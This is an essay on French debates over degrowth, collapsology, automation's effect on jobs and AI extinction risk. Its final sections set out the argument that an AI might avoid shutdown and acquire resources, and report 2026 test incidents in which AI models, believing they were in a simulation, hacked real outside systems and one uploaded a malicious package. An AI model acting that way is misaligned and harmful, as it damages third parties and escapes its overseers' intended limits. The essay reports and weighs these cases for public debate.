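Aghion once boasted that he could demolish degrowth by asking whether people would like to go back to the dentists of the 1930s. But a 10% contraction would return the French economy to roughly its size in the mid-2010s, when dental care was already good. A more serious objection is that a shrinking economy may pay for less research, including research into clean energy. Parrique answers that a planned contraction would free labour, materials and energy for green investment, which is possible if governments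 redirect them.

David Cayla, an economist at the University of Angers and a member of the left-wing collective Les Économistes atterrés, has challenged Parrique on incomes. He points out that if a country produces 100 billion euros less for the market, its people earn 100 billion less, and the state loses tax revenue that pays for public services. He expects a rupture of "violence inouïe" (unheard-of violence) and asks degrowth's supporters to be as honest about it as Churchill was when he spoke of blood and tears.

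Parrique replies that energy and working time are scarcer than money. For example, someone driving a delivery lorry can't spend that hour driving a school bus. He also wants most of the reduction to come from the rich, and cites a calculation by the engineer Clément Caudron that France could halve its GDP without reducing the incomes of the poorer half of the population.

That is hard to reconcile with the income shares he quotes in the same reply. The richer half of French households receive nearly 70% of all income and the poorer half about 30%. If total income fell from 100 to 50 and the poorer half kept its 30, the richer half would have only 20 and would be poorer on average than the other half. The calculation can work only if much of the cut falls on parts of GDP that households never receive as income, such as the replacement of worn-out machines. A decline of 1% a year would be far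 easier to share out but would do much less for the climate.

Degrowth without heavy redistribution would also hurt the poor, whom it promises to protect. Burn-Murdoch cites research by the economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay, who found that as average income rises, the poorest fifth's share of income stays about the same. Parrique objects that this doesn't prove that growth reduces poverty. But if the poorest fifth keep the same share of a growing total, their income grows too. Likewise, unless governments change the shares, a 10% fall in national income cuts the poorest fifth's income by about 10%. The need for redistribution is presumably why Parrique includes social justice in the definition of degrowth.

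He calls degrowth "socially unacceptable but technically straightforward" and green growth the reverse. He also presents degrowth as a precaution, since a country can resume whatever it has stopped if cleaner technology arrives. A flight route can be resumed this way, but a bankrupt manufacturer whose engineers have found other jobs is harder to restart.

### Degrowth is not collapsology

Bouzou's publisher presents him as resisting a catastrophism that assails us from all sides, a target broad enough to include people who disagree with one another. Part of the confusion comes from the word "degrowth". *Plus loin, avec moins*, Delafosse's (2023) review of Parrique's book, describes degrowth as an intellectual tradition, an activist movement and even a bogeyman, with blurred outlines.

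Collapsology is a separate current from degrowth. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens coined the word in *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse", 2015) for the study of the collapse of industrial civilisation and what might follow. Degrowth is a policy that a country could adopt or reject, and its supporters can think collapse unlikely. Collapsologists can also think it is too late for degrowth.

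Bouzou's criticism fits collapsology better. Sesame (2021), a review from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, quotes Servigne and Stevens challenging those who call them pessimists to prove concretely where they are wrong. That puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because nobody can prove that a civilisation won't collapse. La Vie des idées (2015) suggested reading their book as one possible scenario and said its real fault was that it barely discusses the forms a collapse would take. Readers can hardly prepare for a collapse without knowing whether to expect food shortages, bank failures or war.

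In an interview published by IHU (2022), a Brazilian institute, Servigne later conceded that he and his co-author had thought they were doing science but had created a narrative. Their publisher first printed only a thousand copies because it found the book too depressing to sell, but sales have passed 100,000. Bouzou could cite this as proof that fear sells, though interest may have faded since. *La collapsologie est-elle une science ?* (Igalens, 2024) recounts that *Yggdrasil*, the movement's luxurious magazine, folded in November 2022 and that its last editorial included a joke about the symbolism of the closure.

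Some of the harshest critics of collapsology are on the left. The anti-globalisation association Attac calls the field's scientific status very fragile and argues that collapsologists' refusal to discuss capitalism leads them to retreat from politics or even to a reactionary dead end.

Still, Parrique makes it easy to confuse the two currents. His book is called *Ralentir ou périr* ("Slow down or perish"), and *Décroissance choisie ou effondrement subi* (Parrique, 2022) presents a choice between voluntary degrowth and involuntary collapse. Fœssel's complaint about politics under threat of the end applies to both titles, since nobody would choose to perish. The arguments in the two works are more moderate. They concern rates of decoupling and would hold even if the worst outcome were a much poorer and hotter world rather than the end of civilisation.

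### Ecology without prophets of doom

The philosopher Catherine Larrère and the agronomist and sociologist Raphaël Larrère have written about protecting nature for decades. They take ecological danger seriously but reject the certainty of collapse. The subtitle of their 2020 book, *Le pire n'est pas certain* ("The worst is not certain"), describes catastrophism as a form of blindness. According to Hérault, who reviewed it for the French agriculture ministry, they argue that ever darker predictions stun people and take away their will to act by making disaster seem inevitable, instead of encouraging collective projects. The Larrères call for an empirical study of future human needs. They think catastrophe is avoidable, provided that people treat ecology as a political matter and protect it from prophets of doom and their useless fears.

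Bouzou and the Larrères make almost the same complaint about fear, which shows that one can reject catastrophism without thinking that the danger is exaggerated. The Larrères' objection to Dupuy, who wants people to treat disaster as fated, is also close to Bouzou's. But the Larrères want citizens to argue about what to produce and protect, while Bouzou relies more on entrepreneurs.

Aghion's model suggests that the two need each other, because inventors turn to clean technology only after voters have accepted a carbon tax or subsidies. Prospect's *Green growth vs degrowth is a false choice* goes further, arguing that the real conflicts are over who plans the transition and who pays for it. France had such a conflict in 2018, when a planned rise in fuel taxes set off the yellow-vest protests. The protesters' immediate fear was the cost, and the government abandoned the increase.

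## Artificial intelligence: lost jobs and human extinction

Many people fear artificial intelligence because they expect it to take their jobs, a concern as practical as the yellow vests' fear of a fuel bill. A smaller number think it could kill everyone. Bouzou has written a book against the first fear, but its argument is about labour markets and could be right even if the second fear were justified.

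### The end of work

In *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* (2017), Bouzou argues that work will change but won't disappear, and that its end is not even desirable. Jutzet (2018), in *A full employment society is essential*, reviewed the book so approvingly that his views are often hard to tell from Bouzou's. Bouzou begins by tracing resistance to technical progress back to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who suppressed the invention of unbreakable glass. In the nineteenth century the Luddites in England and the canuts, the silk weavers of Lyon, fought the new machines, and today taxi drivers fight Uber.

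Some of these examples fit badly. By Jutzet's own account, Tiberius worried that the glass would make gold and silver less prized, which is a fear about wealth. The canuts' revolt of 1831 was over a minimum price for their cloth. Still, people have often predicted that machines would abolish work, and so far they have been wrong. According to International Labour Office figures cited by Jutzet, world unemployment fell from 6.4% in 2000 to 5.8% in 2016 while the working population grew from 2.8 to 3.4 billion, which means nearly 600 million more people were in work.

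The practical advice is to help workers adapt. Jutzet rejects a tax on robots, closed borders and a basic income premised on the end of work. Bouzou ends the book by dreaming of a world in which workers don't want to retire, though roofers and others in physically demanding jobs may find that dream harder to share than essayists do.

### Creative destruction

Bouzou relies here, as Asterès did in the Uber study, on Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction. Some jobs have to go for others to appear, so a government that protects every existing job also prevents new ones. The Direction générale du Trésor (the French Treasury) describes two opposing effects of AI. Firms that automate tasks need fewer people, which is the displacement effect, but automation also lowers costs, which can stimulate demand.

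Suppose 100 people in a trade each make one unit a day, which sells for 1 euro, and labour is the only cost. A free machine then lets each of them make 1.25 units a day, and competition lowers the price to 0.80 euros. If customers now buy 110 units a day, the trade needs only 88 people, and 12 lose their jobs. But customers now spend 88 euros instead of 100, and if they spend the other 12 on things that people make, that pays for 12 jobs elsewhere. If customers had bought 125 units, all 100 people would have kept their jobs.

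The new jobs may be in another town and require other skills. Jutzet allows for "temporary" technological unemployment in some sectors, but a transition that is short for an economy can last the rest of a worker's career. England's handloom weavers had reason to fear for their own work, even though work in general did not end. Their pay collapsed over several decades while factories hired other people.

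The example also assumes that customers spend their savings on something people make. If machines make that too, the 12 euros go mostly to the owners of the machines. Past automation left plenty of tasks that only people could do, and the main dispute is whether AI will leave such tasks too.

### Robots and full employment

Bouzou's best-known statistic is that unemployment is lowest in the countries with the most robots. Germany, Japan and South Korea fit the pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that robots create jobs. Firms buy robots when they can't find workers, so low unemployment may be why these countries have so many robots. They also have ageing populations, which make labour scarce, and large car or electronics industries, which use many robots and employ many people because they export well.

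Comparing similar firms before and after some of them automate is more informative. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, makes this comparison for French manufacturers and finds that robot adoption had a negative overall effect on industry employment. Firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 later employed more people, which seems to support Bouzou, but their competitors lost business and cut staff.

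Philippe Aghion, Simon Bunel and two colleagues reported more encouraging results the same year. They found that French plants that automated more also employed more people afterwards, and that the effect held across industries that face foreign competition. Some of those gains presumably came from factories abroad losing business. A country can therefore move towards full employment by automating and taking customers from countries that automate less, but not every country can do that at once.

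### Evidence on AI and employment

Bouzou, writing five years before ChatGPT, advised people to concentrate on what they do better than machines. In Jutzet's summary, this means social interaction, artistic creativity and physical coordination, and Jutzet adds that a machine can hardly think up a joke. The advice about creativity has aged badly, since AI now writes, draws and programs. Unédic's *Emploi et IA générative* (2025), a research survey by the body that runs French unemployment insurance, warns that generative AI threatens the tasks of more skilled workers, whom earlier automation had largely spared. Physical coordination has held up better, though Atlantico's *IA et emploi* (2026) suggests that the real upheaval may come later, with robotics.

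The most worrying evidence concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses monthly records of millions of workers from the largest American payroll company to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with occupations in which it can do few. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The comparison is between jobs within the same firm, so a bad year for the firm can't explain the result. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates then rose, which may have hurt junior programmers in particular. But this is probably only part of the explanation, because the pattern was similar when the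 economists left out technology firms.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and hours changed no differently from those of other workers. The data ruled out an average effect larger than 1% on either earnings or hours.

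The two results are compatible. If employers respond to AI by not replacing the juniors who leave, existing employees will notice little, and the loss will fall on graduates who never get a first job. Both studies also describe the effects of systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

In France, the damage so far looks limited. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'intelligence artificielle n'a pas (encore) détruit l'emploi en France* (2026) contrasts public anxiety with more nuanced recent economic studies, but acknowledges job cuts in technology and the difficulties of young graduates. The word "encore" (yet) in its title prudently leaves open the possibility of later losses. In September, Élucid's *L'IA menace déjà le travail et les diplômes* (2026) asked whether graduates were becoming a lost generation and included doctors, lawyers and managers among those threatened.

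Others expect AI to change who earns what more than how many people work. Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot (2026) argue in *IA et travail* that AI will destroy "rentes de complexité" (complexity rents) rather than employment. These rents are presumably the extra income people earn because others find their work hard to follow.

The economist Verdugo (2025) argues in *L'IA et l'emploi* that falling birth rates make severe recruitment difficulties more likely than the end of work. This is a good argument about the next few decades, but a shortage of nurses in 2040 would do little to help a programmer who can't find a first job in 2026.

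In 2024, Bouzou's consultancy, Asterès, produced *L'IA et les chefs d'entreprise artisanale* for FAFCEA, a training fund for the heads of craft businesses. The study shares the book's outlook, though it is not Bouzou's own text. In its most favourable scenario, AI raises productivity by 9% and saves each business head 4.3 hours a week. Across the sector, the scenarios imply between 2.5 and 6.5 billion euros of extra output a year, or time savings equivalent to 78,000 to 197,000 full-time jobs.

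Self-employed plumbers who save four hours can take on more customers or go home earlier. For employees, the same saving could mean redundancies, because the employer decides how to use it. Asterès's figures are therefore good news mainly for the kind of worker it studied, and it couldn't assume the same outcome for a call centre.

By September 2026, the fear had spread to people who could hardly be called resentful intellectuals. Journal du Net's *L'impact financier et économique de l'IA inquiète désormais croissante en haut lieu* (2026) describes technology executives, central bank governors and Nobel-winning economists who increasingly fear that AI will cause a major economic crisis, although a few dissent.

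Optimists usually reply that this has all happened before. In an essay against fear of AI, the European Investment Bank (EIB) argues from history that some tasks will disappear, though not all at once, and that plenty of work will remain. The speed matters because workers need years to retrain and firms need years to reorganise. But the gradual pace is a forecast about AI, and the history of other machines can't guarantee it.

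The economist Wassily Leontief, however, predicted in 1983 that computers and robots would do to people what cars and tractors had done to horses, according to a summary of Daniel Susskind's *Un monde sans travail* on Melchior, a French site for economics teachers. For much of the nineteenth century, steam engines did not reduce the demand for horses, since railways created more goods for them to haul to and from stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States kept growing until the 1910s, when it reached about 26 million. By 1960 it was about 3 million.

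People, unlike horses, can retrain, own shares and vote. This is a good reason to expect that they would fare better than horses did even if machines could do most human work, but it relies on politics and ownership rather than on creative destruction. Bouzou's argument from past false alarms is therefore strong as long as AI leaves valuable tasks to people, and much weaker if it doesn't.

### The fear of extinction

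"AI doom" is critics' name for the view that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who hold this view speak of existential or extinction risk. They argue, roughly, that developers train AI systems by rewarding good results but can't check exactly what the systems have learned to aim at. A slightly wrong aim is a nuisance in a weak system, but if the system became much more capable than people, they might be unable to stop it. Even without any hostility toward people, it could have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any aim.

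No column or interview has come to light in which Bouzou takes a position on this argument, on a moratorium or on the regulation of AI. The example of Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and essayist, suggests that Bouzou's optimism about work doesn't reveal his position either, since an enthusiast for technology can share part of the fear. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, Alexandre complains that France is adapting to AI too slowly and wants to dismiss every senior civil servant who doesn't understand it. Yet he also calls AI an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity, and he would forbid it to improve itself without control or make decisions without human authorisation.

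Some of the strongest warnings have come from inside the industry. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor its competitor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

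Hubinger's estimate is a judgement, because nobody can derive it from past extinctions. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to go into AI safety, so selection partly explains their concern. But they know the systems well, and the estimate would matter even if it were ten times too high. The risk would still be 1% in ten years, for a harm much larger than any in the earlier example of expected loss.

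Failed tests provided more concrete evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company was testing their hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

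These incidents show that an AI system can do real damage to outsiders without anyone intending it, and that it can hold on to a false belief about its situation despite contrary evidence. They don't show that the models had aims of their own, since the testers had asked them to hack and they hacked the wrong targets. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, though these don't include a separate incident that British government testers reported. Someone who fears extinction can reply that reckless pursuit of an assigned task is what the argument predicts, and that a safeguard is poor if one human error can make it fail. Still, overpowering humanity is far beyond breaking into a company's network, and the incidents provide no estimate of how likely AI systems are to get from one to the other.

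The French state has paid more attention to AI's opportunities. In March 2024, a national commission on AI that Aghion chaired with Anne Bouverot urged the government to invest heavily and said it did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment or automatically speed up growth. Critics in France faulted the commission for neglecting safety. They could cite Aghion's own model of clean and dirty technology. By the same reasoning, researchers who follow profits will probably make AI more capable before they make it safe, unless governments change the incentives.

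### Critics who fear AI but not extinction

Bouzou divides people into the frightened and the confident, but some of the best-known French critics of AI don't fit this division. The sociologist Antonio Casilli and *NVO*, the magazine of the CGT union, reject extinction fears as useful to the industry and emphasize the harm AI is doing now.

In *En attendant les robots* ("Waiting for the robots", 2019), Casilli argued that the great replacement of workers by machines is largely a show, because automated services depend on many poorly paid people who label images, check answers and correct mistakes. He and his colleagues estimated that about 260,000 people in France did such microwork at least occasionally. Casilli therefore agrees with Bouzou that work isn't about to vanish, but he thinks that much of what remains is hidden, insecure and badly paid. Employment statistics alone aren't enough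 to settle their disagreement, since someone who labels images for a few euros an hour may count as employed.

The journalist Prévost (2024), in *Les prophètes de l'IA*, explains how extinction could be a selling point. Start-ups tell investors that the end of time is near and that AI will become so intelligent that it is divine, able to save humanity or annihilate it. A product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, and its makers can present themselves as the only people competent to control it. Ifri (2024), a French institute of international relations, warns that stories about AI, from limitless science to human extinction, shape its development and regulation and risk creating disproportionate expectations. If Prévost is right, some of the merchants of fear are entrepreneurs, whom Bouzou relies on for progress.

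But a claim can be profitable for the person making it and still be true. Readers of the Uber study had to check its content as well as its funding, and readers of warnings about AI have to do the same. The commercial explanation also fits a chief executive better than it fits Coxon, who left his job and accused his former employer of irresponsibility. Present and future harms can both be real, even if they compete for attention. A company that underpays the people who label its data could also build a system it can't control.

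### Past alarms and systems that act on their own

The history of machines and jobs shows that people have often feared new technology too much. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much calm about extinction this history can justify. If we know only that the last *n* alarms were false, the probability that the next one is true is 1 divided by *n* + 2. After ten false alarms, that is one in twelve, or about 8%, which is not far below Hubinger's estimate. It would take 98 false alarms to reach 1%.

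Even this assumes that the new alarm is like the old ones. The alarms about jobs were false because displaced workers found other work and customers spent the money they saved on other things. Neither mechanism would stop an AI system acting against people's wishes. A power loom also stayed where its owner put it, and he could switch it off, whereas the Claude models reached strangers' computers. Nobody would be left to record a true alarm about extinction, so a list of such alarms will contain only false ones, however high the risk was. Its length is therefore much weaker evidence than two centuries of employment figures.

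An optimist can do better by examining the argument for extinction itself, which depends on five things going wrong. Someone has to build systems far more capable than people, the systems have to have harmful aims, tests have to miss those aims, developers have to lose control, and nobody can regain it in time. If each step has a 60% probability given the previous ones, the risk is about 8%. If each has a 30% probability, the risk is about 0.2%. The optimist can reasonably argue for the lower numbers, but needs evidence about AI to do so.

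The best such evidence would be that people correct dangerous technology as they go. Flying became safe because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers and airlines changed their practices. AI may follow the same path, with small failures giving developers time to prevent large ones. The incidents of 2026 could be an example, since the companies noticed them and made them public. But this works only if the early failures are small, the systems don't hide them, and companies act on what they learn even when it delays a product. Coxon's accusation that the companies behave irresponsibly therefore matters as much to the optimist's case as his warning about extinction.
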